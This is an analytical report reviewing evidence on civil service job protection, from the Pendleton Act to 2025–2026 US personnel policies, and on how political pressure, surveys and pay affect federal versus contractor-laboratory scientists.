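Counting how many people left an agency doesn't show how the same people would have fared under other rules, so researchers look for cases in which the rules changed for some employees but not others. The Pendleton Act of 1883 is a useful case because it brought competitive examinations to large federal offices first and to many smaller ones years later.

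### Post offices after the Pendleton Act

Before the Pendleton Act, local party bosses filled post offices with their supporters, and clerks often lost their jobs after an election. The act first covered post offices with at least 50 employees, in 23 cities. A presidential order in 1893 extended it to 556 more cities. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used this timing to study 2,319 cities.

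The main measure of performance was the number of errors in routing mail between cities. Clerks of the Railway Mail Service, a separate branch of the Post Office, counted these errors, so a local office could not improve its record by underreporting them.

Aneja and Xu used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a reformed group with the change in an unreformed one.

| | Errors per year before | Errors per year after | Change |
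|---|---|---|---|
| Average reformed office | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Average unreformed office | 100 | 110 | +10% |

Looking only at the reformed offices, one would credit the reform with a 10 percent improvement. But errors rose by 10 percent elsewhere, perhaps because people were sending more mail. Without the reform, the reformed offices would presumably have gone from 200 errors to 220. They made 180, which is 18 percent fewer. Researchers usually do this calculation in logarithms, which lets them compare percentage changes in offices of very different sizes:

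(ln 180 − ln 200) − (ln 110 − ln 100) ≈ −0.20, which corresponds to a fall of 18 percent.

The estimate is valid only if errors in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the reform. Nobody can observe this directly, and there was reason to doubt it because the reformed cities were larger and might have been improving for other reasons. Aneja and Xu found that errors had followed similar trends in both groups before the reform, and they found no sign that telegraph or railroad employment grew faster in the reformed places. The most persuasive check is that errors fell in a similar pattern after both 1883 and 1893. If the reform didn't cause this, something else would have had to affect the biggest cities in one decade and smaller ones in the next. The evidence is weakest for the first wave, which covers few cities and has only four years of earlier data.

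The reform cut errors by 15 to 20 percent, largely by keeping people long enough to learn the work. About 18 percent of postal workers left in a typical year, and the reform lowered that share by 4.5 to 5 percentage points, mostly in presidential election years, when errors also fell most. Patronage appointees already in their jobs became less likely to leave too. Better recruits do not seem to have been the main reason for the improvement, because half the staff of the average reformed office were still patronage appointees five years later.

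### Why customs houses did not improve

The same law applied to the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. Moreira and Pérez (2021), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, compared the 11 customs districts that had to use exams with smaller districts that did not. Turnover fell in the districts with exams as well, and new employees in the examined jobs were 9 percentage points more likely to have come from a professional occupation. However, these districts did not collect revenue more cheaply.

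| | Post offices | Customs houses |
|---|---|---|
| Places reformed | Nearly 600 cities | 11 districts |
| Staff covered | All clerks and carriers | Most jobs paying $900 a year or more, but not the top managers |
| Effect on departures | Down 4.5 to 5 points a year, from 18% | Down 12.6 points over two years, against 47% in the comparison districts |
| Measure of performance | Misrouted mail | Revenue collected per dollar spent |
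| Effect on performance | 15–20% fewer errors | No detectable change |

The results differed partly because customs officials could get around the law. Jobs paying less than $900 a year needed no examination, and the share of employees in exempt jobs rose by 18 percentage points, from a starting level below 15 percent. In Burlington, Vermont, the number of jobs subject to examination fell from 21 to 3 under one collector. The Civil Service Commission complained that officials could exempt a job by lowering its salary or changing its title. The collectors who ran the districts also remained political appointees, and there is some evidence that the choice of collector affected results. In the published version of their paper, Moreira and Pérez called the law's incomplete reach "key for this partial success."

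Another reason is that 11 districts are too few for a precise estimate. The customs data can rule out a revenue increase of more than 21 percent or an expense cut of more than 17 percent, but not smaller improvements. Aneja and Xu point out that their own estimate falls within the customs study's margin of error, so the two results may not conflict. Revenue per dollar is also a poor measure of accuracy, because an appraiser who stopped overcharging importers would have lowered that figure.

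The two papers also describe the law differently. Aneja and Xu write that it protected employees from arbitrary firing, while Moreira and Pérez stress that it gave them no tenure, quoting the Civil Service Commission's 1883 statement that the power to remove "for even the most partisan and selfish reasons remains unchanged." The commission's account seems more reliable because the commission administered the law, although the act did forbid firing someone for refusing to make political contributions.

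If so, these studies are mainly evidence for merit hiring and provide little evidence about the right to appeal a dismissal. Bosses fired fewer people because they could no longer give the jobs to friends, but that does not deter an official who only wants to remove a scientist.

### A change of mayor in Brazil

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2018) examines what happens when politicians have wide control over staff. Brazilian mayors run most of the country's primary schools and appoint about 60 percent of their headmasters. The study uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing towns where the ruling party narrowly lost the 2008 or 2012 election with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two sets of towns should otherwise be similar.

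A change in the party in office raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 points for teachers. A year later, test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a drop roughly a third as large as the gains from some of the most successful education programs. Two thirds of the teachers had tenure, but the town could still transfer them between schools. Tenure that allows such transfers may protect employees' pay without keeping their team together.

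Nothing changed in schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control, such as state and private schools. This comparison comes closer than any other in these studies to testing the distance theory, and the result favors it. But the Energy Department has more power over its laboratory contractors than the mayor had over those schools, because it pays the contractors and decides whether to keep them.

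The result may not hold in other countries. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian findings but found no effect on test scores in Chile using the same method. The Brazilian study compares towns with and without a change of party, not protected and unprotected teachers, so it cannot show how much harm stronger job protection would have prevented.

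### Who leaves when the president changes

American civil servants have been much more stable. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million people. Political appointees changed with the president. Among career staff, the share of Democrats stayed nearly constant under two presidents from each party, and the paper found no evidence that belonging to the president's party helped their careers.

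That is good evidence that the protections prevented large-scale partisan replacement, at least until 2019. It is weaker evidence about pressure on scientists, because punishing a few researchers for their findings would not noticeably change the party balance of the workforce. The data also exclude the Defense Department and some other sensitive employers.

Elections affect turnover more among senior career staff than in the federal workforce overall. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, compared career employees' departures across agencies and years. According to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*, their records covered 3.5 million people between 1988 and 2011, including four changes of president. Transitions had little effect on agencies' overall workforces. But in the first three years of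 an administration, political factors raised turnover among senior career staff by 30.9 percent in some agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. At that rate, an agency that would normally lose 10 of every 100 senior career staff would lose about 13.

Bolton and colleagues had to rely on estimates of each agency's general political outlook, so they could not tell whether the people who left were the ones who disagreed with the president. A higher departure rate also does not separate people who resigned on principle from those whom officials had sidelined. In either case, a rule against unfair dismissal does little to keep a laboratory chief who has lost her influence and wants to leave.

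### Politicization and expertise

The people who stay may also invest less in their work. Richardson surveyed federal executives and found that those who considered their agency politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise. But executives who disagreed with the political appointees were also more likely to call their agency politicized, so some may have been describing their own frustration. A survey cannot easily separate that from real interference.

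Gailmard and Patty (2007) use a mathematical model to study when officials will spend effort learning skills that are useful only in their government job. Officials who care about policy will learn the skills if the legislature lets them use their judgment, but those who do not care have little reason to. In the model, an agency therefore gets its experts by giving power to people with strong policy views, and a neutral expert staff is not a stable outcome. The model fits a specialist in one agency's regulations better than it fits a physicist or a software engineer, who usually arrives with training that other employers also value.

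### The cost of keeping people who disagree

Spenkuch and colleagues also found a drawback to protection. They followed more than 15,000 procurement officers, who award and supervise government contracts, and compared each officer's results under presidents of the two parties. When the president was not from the officer's party, cost overruns rose by about 1 percent of the contract's initial value, an increase of about 6 percent over the average overrun. Complex contracts also ran late more often.

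The officers' contracts were no harder in those years. Federal employees reported in surveys that they worked harder and identified more with their agency when their own party was in power, which suggests a loss of morale under the other party. A protected employee can evidently lose enthusiasm for an administration's goals and keep the job, which supports the complaint that civil service rules shelter weak performance.

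However, the finding is a limited argument for at-will employment. The same officers had done better under a different president, so the study does not identify permanently bad employees whom an agency ought to remove. It also includes no unprotected officers for comparison. Replacing disaffected officers after each election would bring back the kind of turnover that made the old post offices unreliable. Skill also matters in procurement. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, found that more competent federal offices had fewer delays and smaller overruns.

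Other evidence on poor performance is less direct. Moreira and Pérez could not rule out that customs employees hired by examination made less effort than patronage appointees, who might lose their jobs if they disappointed their patrons. Akhtari and colleagues accept that political control can make officials more accountable. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu called the power to hire and fire "a double-edged sword" because politicians need some control over staff but can also abuse it.

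More recent evidence comes from American states that have made their employees at-will. The Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce* reports that the group's study of these states found no consistent gains in performance. Turnover was higher, at more than 16 percent in Texas compared with 5.9 percent in the federal government in 2023, according to the group's figures in Government Executive (2026). The Partnership opposes the new federal schedule. States also differ from the federal government in pay and kinds of work, so job protection may explain only part of the gap in turnover.

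None of these studies measured how many poor performers keep their jobs because of civil service rules. The federal supervisors who said in surveys that they could not remove such employees may well be right, but nobody has shown how much output the government would gain by making removal easier. In a Cato Institute brief, Moreira and Pérez called the direct evidence on whether less political control attracts and retains better staff "remarkably limited."

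### The first study of the 2025 changes

*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to study the second Trump administration's personnel policies. It compares federal employees with similar state and local government employees in a Gallup panel that surveys about 20,000 American workers each quarter. The two groups' answers had followed parallel trends since 2022.

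Job satisfaction among federal employees fell by about 0.40 standard deviations in the second quarter of 2025 and was still well below trend in early 2026. The share looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points in early 2025, but this increase disappeared later in the year, possibly because some of those most eager to leave had already accepted the deferred resignation offer. Democrats and independents reacted strongly and Republicans much less, but Fenizia and Makridis found no partisan difference in who left.

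That last result suggests that the departures had not made the workforce noticeably more Republican by early 2026, but it does not show whether people left particular fields of research. The hiring freeze, the resignation offer, the return to offices and the threat of at-will status came at almost the same time, so the study measures their combined effect and cannot isolate the damage from weaker job protection. The study mainly measures attitudes, and any effect on the quality of government work may take longer to appear.

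Measuring which agencies the administration targeted is even harder. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) covers 123 agencies but records only whether each had forced layoffs, because reliable layoff counts were often unavailable. It also leaves out employees who took the resignation offer.

### How far the results apply to scientists

The finding that turnover damages performance probably applies to research too, perhaps more strongly. A postal clerk could learn most of the job in a year or two, while a group that maintains a measurement standard may depend on knowledge that took decades to build. Scientists can also find work elsewhere more easily than most clerks, so the threat of losing a job may frighten them less and drive more of them out.

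The performance results are harder to apply to technical staff. Officials and postal employees generally want the mail to arrive, so counting delivery errors measures something both value. Politicization of science is a problem because an official may prefer a less accurate answer. A laboratory could publish on time, stay within its budget and keep all its staff while quietly dropping the tests most likely to embarrass the administration, and none of the measures in these studies would detect it.

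The Pendleton Act also reduced very high turnover in a patronage system, so removing protections from a stable modern workforce would not necessarily reverse that effect, particularly if merit hiring stays in place. The finding that elections mainly affect senior staff comes from a period when few career employees were at-will. The Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* (2026) identified 137 job postings by August 2026 that mentioned possible or certain placement in the new schedule, including some for engineers.

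### What a federal-contractor comparison would need

All of these studies compare public employees with other public employees, or the same employees under different politicians. None compares federal scientists with scientists at contractor-operated laboratories, so they cannot show which group is safer.

Such a study would need personnel records from the contractors that match the federal ones, with the same definitions of resignation, layoff and dismissal. It would also need to separate pressure on particular research from general cuts, for example by comparing fields that a new administration dislikes with fields that it favors, at both kinds of employer. Suppose that after an election the yearly departure rate at federal laboratories rises by 8 percentage points in disfavored fields and 3 points in favored ones, while at contractor laboratories it rises by 4 points and 3 points. The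 extra loss in disfavored fields is 5 points for federal staff and 1 point for contractor staff, which would support the distance theory.

NIST might be a better place to try this than the Energy Department, the more obvious choice. Only one Energy Department laboratory has federal scientists, so anything unusual that happened there would look like an effect of civil service status. At NIST, permanent employees and associates share buildings, leaders and research programs. Many associates are on short appointments, so they would leave more often in any year, but the method can allow for this difference if it stays constant over time.

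Small numbers would be a problem in either place. Even a simple comparison would need about 350 scientists in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of yearly departures from 6 to 12 percent. It would need more if colleagues tend to leave together. The study would also have to track the research, because departure counts would miss scientists who kept their jobs by withholding results. For example, it could record how long each paper waited for internal approval and whether its conclusions changed before approval.

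## Surveys and hiring documents: pressure to show loyalty

A scientist who expects trouble over a result can drop the project, soften the wording or never submit the paper. She does not appear in any record of dismissals, so recorded dismissals can fall even as the pressure grows. Suppose 100 scientists get unwelcome results in a year. Under mild pressure, 60 publish and officials dismiss 6 of them. Under severe pressure, only 5 publish and officials dismiss 2 of them. Dismissals have fallen by two thirds, but the risk of being dismissed for publishing has risen from 10 percent to 40 percent.

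Evidence of this kind of pressure has to come from other sources, mainly documents in which officials tell applicants and staff what they expect, and surveys in which staff report how they have reacted.

### The essay question

In May 2025 the White House and OPM published a Merit Hiring Plan that added four essay questions to applications for career jobs. Some covered ordinary matters such as work ethic, but one asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" and told them to name one or two that were significant to them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor* explains that the plan covered postings at grade GS-5 and above, which includes almost any research job on the government's main pay scale.

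Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025) reports that the questions had appeared on over 5,800 listings by November 2025, including those for a meat cutter and a laundry worker. *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions that sued, says the number of postings had passed 70,000 by September 2026.

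OPM began to retreat within weeks of publishing the plan. Government Executive (2025) describes a June memo that warned hiring managers not to use the answers as an "ideological litmus test." When the unions sued in November, OPM director Scott Kupor said that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions "cannot consider political or ideological beliefs" (Bloomberg Government, *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*).

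The question can reasonably be defended because civil servants must carry out an elected president's lawful policies. A nuclear engineer could answer it by describing technical work that one of those policies requires, but the question makes much less sense for a meat cutter. It also asks which policies matter to the applicant personally, and applicants who leave the optional essay blank cannot know how the reader will interpret the omission.

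On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Boston barred OPM, while the case continues, from enforcing its instruction to include the question. He found that the practice would irreparably harm applicants and that the unions would probably win, but concluded that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). Federal workers had said in affidavits that the question discouraged them from speaking freely. Their statements are good evidence that some people felt pressure, but not of how often an essay decided who got a job.

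### Political appointees and new hires

The danger of the essay depends partly on who reads it. The hiring plan requires "agency leadership, or their designees" to take part throughout the process, as quoted in *Judge stays Trump regime’s ‘loyalty question’ for federal job applicants* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in a left-wing newspaper. The unions argue that political appointees will therefore see the answers before anyone makes a final choice. But a designee could be a career manager, so practice may differ between agencies.

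In October 2025 President Trump also ordered agencies to set up hiring committees that include the deputy head and the chief of staff, who are usually political appointees. The committees must approve each vacancy before it is filled. A committee that decides only how many chemists the agency needs has little influence over any particular finding, but one that sees names and essays can choose among the candidates.

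Both powers affect newcomers and anyone applying for a promotion through an open competition, but they do not threaten a scientist who already has a permanent post and wants to stay in it. The tenure theory does not cover this pressure, because the right to appeal a dismissal does not help someone the agency never hired.

### Nondisclosure agreements

OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), a May notice, proposed a standard form that agencies could ask new and current employees to sign. The form covered all "non-public, confidential, or proprietary information," including "pre-decisional or deliberative material" that the law already barred them from releasing. The signed form would go into the employee's personnel folder and move with her between agencies.

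OPM wrote that the form would add no new restrictions and would preserve the right to report wrongdoing. But an employee would have to know the existing law to know what she had promised. An unpublished test result might well count as pre-decisional, and a scientist who was unsure would have a good reason to say nothing.

Most of the leaks OPM cited involved physical danger, such as advance word of immigration raids and of a military operation in Venezuela. But OPM also cited a news report that agencies had privately criticized its plan for rating employees. That example is closest to a scientist's situation because it concerned professional disagreement with a policy.

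OPM received more than 30,000 comments on the draft. Critics told OPM that the agreement would violate the First Amendment and discourage whistleblowers (Wagner, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*, 2026). The final version, announced on December 8, 2026, is a certification instead of a contract, and each agency decides whether to use it. An agency can make signing a condition of access to sensitive information (Associated Press, *Trump administration lets agencies offer nondisclosure certification*, WDBO, 2026). It can then reassign or fire an employee who refuses to sign if the job requires that access.

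The final nondisclosure agreement keeps whistleblower protections, but lawyers still expect it to discourage people from reporting problems, according to *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions* (Wagner, 2026). Earlier in the year, an Environmental Protection Agency employee said the plan was "meant to try and suppress our freedom to speak" (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump admin signs off on NDA for federal employees*). Kupor pointed out that private companies routinely require such agreements, but those mostly protect a company's own business, whereas the public pays for a government laboratory's results and may need to know them.

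When OPM announced the draft agreement, it said agencies could use the form for "covered employees and contractors" who routinely handle protected information. A scientist at a contractor-operated laboratory might therefore have to sign, but only if the sponsoring agency adopts the form and applies it to her.

### Bonuses for reclassified staff

In the June 2026 order that moved the first jobs into Schedule Policy/Career, the White House also told agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for employees in those jobs and told OPM to begin creating a presidential award for them. Both are supposed to reward "outstanding work," but the order does not define that term or set any amounts.

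Bonuses for senior managers are common and need not be tied to loyalty. The American Federation of Government Employees objects to combining rewards with threats. It told McKenzie that staff who carry out the administration's aims may earn more while "anyone deemed insubordinate could be fired at a moment's notice." Kupor had described senior officials in the schedule as "responsible for advancing President Trump's agenda," so a manager could reasonably suspect that enthusiasm for the agenda would count as good work.

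Few laboratory scientists qualify for the bonuses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Rapid Analysis Highlights Further Damage to Federal Science* (2026) estimates that the order could affect up to 816 people in positions that support science, about a tenth of the total. The group opposes the schedule and defines these positions broadly. The bonuses are more likely to influence managers who approve research than the people who do it.

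Contractor staff cannot draw on the pool, and the performance fee for running Berkeley Lab goes to the university. A federal official who wanted to reward a cooperative scientist there would have to persuade her employer to do it.

### What OPM's ban can do

OPM denies that any of this amounts to a loyalty test. Its announcement of the Schedule Policy/Career rule says the rule "explicitly prohibits political patronage, loyalty tests, or political discrimination," and it promises to review agencies' actions. The June 2025 memo serves a similar purpose for hiring in general.

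These prohibitions make it risky for an official to demand a pledge openly, and they give employees a written rule to cite. But a manager who picks a candidate for her enthusiastic essay can say he chose her because she interviewed well. The essay question gives him information about political beliefs that he does not need and is forbidden to act on, so removing the question is probably a more reliable safeguard than telling managers to ignore the answers.

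Enforcement is also weak for reclassified employees, who must take a complaint about a loyalty test to the agency that allegedly imposed it. The bonuses are a lesser worry because nothing in the order links them to political views, though it is too early to judge how agencies will award them.

### Instructions to the laboratories

The essay question does not apply to contractor jobs because the university or company does its own hiring. Federal officials can still influence the laboratories through the work they fund. Little is public about how they do this, partly because the Energy Department often writes to its contractors directly and neither side has to publish the letters. The lack of published instructions is therefore poor evidence that the laboratories received few.

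One instruction clearly affected individual scientists, because it changed what they had to write in proposals to win funding. In January 2025 the department's Office of Science stopped requiring research proposals, including those from its laboratories, to contain a plan for promoting diversity and inclusion. But this removed a requirement introduced under President Biden, and a scientist who disliked the old rule could fairly say that it had required her to display agreement with that administration's views.

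In September 2025, according to press reports, an official in the department's efficiency and renewable energy office emailed staff there a list of terms to avoid, including "climate change," "decarbonization" and "sustainable." The department denied having any directive against such phrases. The email went to federal employees, but their office provides most of the Colorado renewable energy laboratory's budget. Laboratory managers who learned of the list would have had a reason to change their own wording even without an order.

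President Trump's broader "Gold Standard Science" order of May 2025 requires agencies to support research that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review, which few scientists would oppose. It also puts a political appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations, including correcting scientific information, and tells agencies to hold contractors to the same standards where practicable. The appointee could use this power to correct real errors or to suppress accurate findings they dislike.

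The Energy Department has used the slogan for something much more routine. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), an August announcement, presents a revision of the department's operating rules as part of the Gold Standard effort. The department worked with laboratory leaders to remove duplicate requirements, and says this will give researchers more time for science. The announcement does not mention what scientists may conclude or publish. Berkeley scientists can also cite the publication right in the university's contract.

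| Demand | Federal scientists | Contractor scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on the president's priorities | Reached individual applicants until the court's order | Did not apply |
| Approval of hires by political appointees | Affects individual applicants | Does not apply to the contractor's own hiring |
| Nondisclosure form | Reaches individuals if their agency adopts it | Possible if the sponsoring agency extends it to them |
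| Schedule Policy/Career bonuses | Mostly reach managers | Do not apply |
| End of diversity plans in proposals | Reached individuals who applied to the Office of Science | Reached individuals who applied to the Office of Science |
| Disputed list of climate terms | Reached staff of one Energy Department office | Any influence was indirect |
| Gold Standard Science | Covers individuals who produce or use scientific information | Can cover individuals; the 2026 operating rules mainly concern management |

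The documents support the distance theory on hiring, because federal applicants faced a direct political question and the contractors' applicants did not. The support is weaker on research content, because the same sponsor can attach conditions to work at both kinds of laboratory.

### What federal scientists reported before 2025

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes political interference in research, has surveyed federal scientists under several presidents. In February and March 2018, it worked with a survey center at Iowa State University to send a survey to more than 63,000 career staff at 16 agencies. About 4,200 replied, just under 7 percent. *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* (Carter, 2018) describes the effort to keep the replies anonymous.

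Respondents reported censorship by political leaders, and some said they had begun censoring themselves without being told to, according to Government Executive's *Federal Scientists Feel Stymied by Censorship, Politicization, and Departures* (2018). Half said political interests made it harder for their agency to base decisions on science.

Government Executive reported that that share had dropped to just over a third when the group asked again in 2022, under President Biden. Eight in ten said their agency followed its scientific integrity policy. The improvement is plausible, but the later survey covered only six agencies, none of them NIST. The group sent it to 46,616 people, and 1,828 of them, less than 4 percent, replied. PEER, an organization that supports public employees who report environmental wrongdoing, called this a "small, self-selected response" and doubted that it represented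 federal scientists as a whole.

These surveys show that civil servants began censoring themselves well before the 2025 changes, while nearly all career scientists still had full protection against dismissal. The tenure theory predicts that protected scientists will object openly, but some evidently did not.

### The 2025 staff survey

OPM used to ask federal employees each year whether they could disclose a suspected violation of law "without fear of reprisal," a question listed in the Interior Department's 2024 survey report. In August 2025, OPM canceled that year's survey, saying it wanted to revise the questions and avoid the cost. The Partnership for Public Service then ran its own version, open to all federal employees from November 10 to December 19, and 11,083 people answered.

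*Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) reports that 22.5 percent of respondents were confident they could report a violation without retaliation, compared with 71.9 percent in the last official results, from 2024. Favorable answers to a question about political coercion fell from 56 percent to 25.2 percent.

The Partnership for Public Service weighted the replies using a method based on the official survey's, but acknowledges that the two surveys are not directly comparable. FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports Kupor's criticism that 11,000 replies from two million employees is a response rate of about 0.5 percent, which he compares unfavorably with telemarketing. In 2024, about 36,000 people at the Interior Department alone answered a typical question on the official survey.

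Kupor is right to be cautious, but the low response rate would exaggerate fear only if frightened employees were more likely to answer than others. If confidence had not changed since 2024, the 2025 figure would require employees who lacked it to have replied at about nine times the rate of those who had it. That is possible when only one employee in 180 replies, but it is a very large difference, and the Gallup panel described earlier found a sharp fall in federal job satisfaction by a different method. Fear of retaliation probably increased, but the size of the increase is unknown.

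Later figures may be harder to compare. *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, 2026) announced in July that OPM would stop running the government-wide survey and leave each agency to conduct its own. Agencies can also choose which results to publish, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency*. An agency where fear is widespread would have the most reason to withhold its results, and its staff might hesitate to answer their own employer honestly.

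### When fear decides who answers

Response bias can make fear look more or less common than it is. The Wildlife Society's *Has Trump admin affected ecological research and management* describes both possibilities for a survey on how recent federal policies had affected this work. People hurt most by the new policies may have been more eager to reply, while government employees and immigrants may have stayed away because they feared retaliation.

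For example, suppose 30 percent of a laboratory's staff fear retaliation. They will make up 46 percent of respondents if they are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, but only 18 percent if they are half as likely. The survey could therefore overstate or understate how common the fear is, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

Interviews have the same weakness. In *Reporting in a time of widespread fear*, a journalist's account for *Physics Today*, Feder says that fear among researchers has made her work harder. Public punishments give people some reason to be afraid. *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts*, from Inside Climate News, reports that in the summer of 2025 at least two agencies put on leave staff who had criticized the administration's actions, and that some of them later lost their jobs.

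A list experiment can reduce the fear of answering because no respondent has to admit anything. Researchers give half the staff a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus a fifth statement, such as "I have withheld a result because of how officials might react." If the average count is 2.1 in the first half and 2.3 in the second, about 20 percent have withheld a result. The method needs a large sample to be precise, and it still misses anyone too afraid to open the survey.

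### The missing survey of laboratory staff

No comparable public survey of contractor laboratory staff seems to exist. Laboratories may survey their own employees, but outsiders cannot use unpublished results to determine whether those scientists feel freer than scientists at NIST.

The closest substitutes cover broader groups. The American Institute of Physics surveyed more than 2,000 members of its societies in summer 2026. Of these, 19 percent had lost funding for a planned activity because of recent policy changes, and 2 percent had lost a job. The main results, given in McKenzie's *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (2026), concern money, recruitment and travel more than fear.

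Research on university scientists is more relevant. The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* describes academics who have begun to censor themselves since January 2025. They are not civil servants, and many have tenure. Like laboratory staff, they depend on federal money but work for a separate employer, which evidently does not prevent self-censorship. They may not be typical of laboratory scientists, however, since academics often apply for their own grants and can feel more personally exposed than members of a large laboratory team might.

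The lack of survey data from the laboratories biases the comparison against the civil service. Federal employees have said in surveys that they are afraid, but contractor employees have had little chance to say whether they are, so a reader could easily mistake their silence for confidence. Contractor employees might be just as afraid, or even more afraid where managers are worried about contract renewal, particularly if they are at-will and have seen colleagues laid off.

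## Pay data: what each employer can offer technical staff

A scientist who could easily earn more elsewhere has less to lose by publishing an unwelcome result, but she is also harder for the government to hire and keep. Better pay is one of the oldest arguments for contractor-operated laboratories. President Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, examined that argument in 1962.

### The Bell Report

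Kennedy had asked for a review of federal research contracts, partly because contractors paid more than the government and critics suspected agencies of using them to get around civil service rules. By then about 80 percent of federal research spending went through outside institutions.

The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report, found that low salaries were a major obstacle to good federal science. For at least ten years, the government had failed to attract or keep its share of new PhDs in mathematics and physics, top engineering graduates and senior laboratory directors. Recent raises had gone mainly to the lower grades. As a result, many officials running large research programs earned much less than the contractor staff who carried out parts of them.

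Contractor-operated laboratories eased the problem because they could hire more flexibly while the government kept most of its control. But contractors also offered better salaries, better facilities and more interesting assignments, which drew scientists away from federal laboratories. The Bureau of the Budget thought one of the most serious effects was that agencies could turn to contractors instead of fixing their own laboratories.

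The report's main remedy was to raise federal pay to match similar private jobs and to reimburse contractors by the same standard. Salaries above about $25,000, roughly $270,000 in 2026 prices, would need approval from an official who reported directly to the head of the agency. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) told Congress he had approved the report, and Congress adopted the comparability principle for federal salaries later that year.

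The report credited nonprofit organizations with some independence from the government, though it did not recommend contracting as a defense against politicians. It warned that close control by one agency could make policy research less objective, so it favored letting groups such as the RAND Corporation work for several clients. Most national laboratories have less of this safeguard because they depend heavily on the Energy Department.

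### The federal ceiling

The General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal employees. It has 15 grades of ten steps each and adds a supplement for local labor costs. By law, the total cannot exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) gives that rate as $197,200.

Because of the pay ceiling, the top steps of a grade can all pay the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, lists $197,200 for each of the last three steps of grade 15. In Washington, where the grade starts at $169,279, the top step would pay about $220,000 without the ceiling, so the most experienced employees there lose about $23,000 a year.

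Federal pay is still far from the comparability that Bell recommended. The Federal Salary Council, an advisory body, estimated that federal employees earned 24.72 percent less in 2024 than people in similar private jobs, according to Government Executive. The formula in the pay law would have raised locality pay by an average of 18.88 percent in 2026, at a cost of $24 billion in the first year. President Trump used his power to set a smaller increase, 1 percent for most staff. The full increase would have done little for a researcher already at the pay ceiling.

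The president's plan for 2027 freezes base and locality rates for the General Schedule and some other pay systems, according to OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel* (2026). Government Executive quotes his letter as promising that the freeze would not harm recruitment or retention. In the letter's next paragraph, he ordered a 3.8 percent raise for law enforcement staff to improve both. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Critical employees will begin to retire’*, reports workers' warnings that the freeze will drive people out. Inflation was 3.3 percent when the president announced the freeze. At that rate, a frozen salary would lose about 3 percent of its value in a year. Congress could still intervene, as it did each of the three times he proposed a freeze in his first term.

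### Pay bands at NIST

NIST has more freedom than most agencies to set pay below the ceiling. In 1986 Congress ordered a pay experiment there, which began in January 1988 and became permanent in 1996. It replaced the grades with broad pay bands and linked raises to performance ratings. In an older description, NIST says the system also reduced paperwork and gave managers more authority over personnel decisions. The system covered all NIST employees except the director and workers paid by the hour under the federal wage system.

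In NIST's 2026 pay chart for the Washington area (NIST 2026), Band IV for scientists and engineers combines grades 13 and 14 and runs from $121,785 to $187,093. A manager can start an engineer anywhere in that range, or raise her pay by up to $65,000 over the years without promoting her. Band V, which corresponds to grade 15, runs from $169,279 to the usual maximum of $197,200.

The experiment shows that flexible pay can coexist with civil service protections. NIST's continued use of flexible pay does not show how many scientists it hired or kept as a result, since an agency might keep a pay system simply because its managers like it.

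Performance pay also makes staff more vulnerable to political pressure. A General Schedule employee who does acceptable work gets most of her raises automatically as she gains experience. At NIST, a manager under pressure from above could give a scientist a mediocre rating and withhold her raise, which is much easier than dismissing her. Since September 2026, the same rating has also counted heavily in layoff decisions.

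### Paying above the ceiling

An agency can request critical position pay to exceed the normal pay limit. According to OPM, the job must require an extremely high level of expertise and be critical to an important mission, and the agency may pay only what it needs to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. The law allows no more than 800 such positions across the government.

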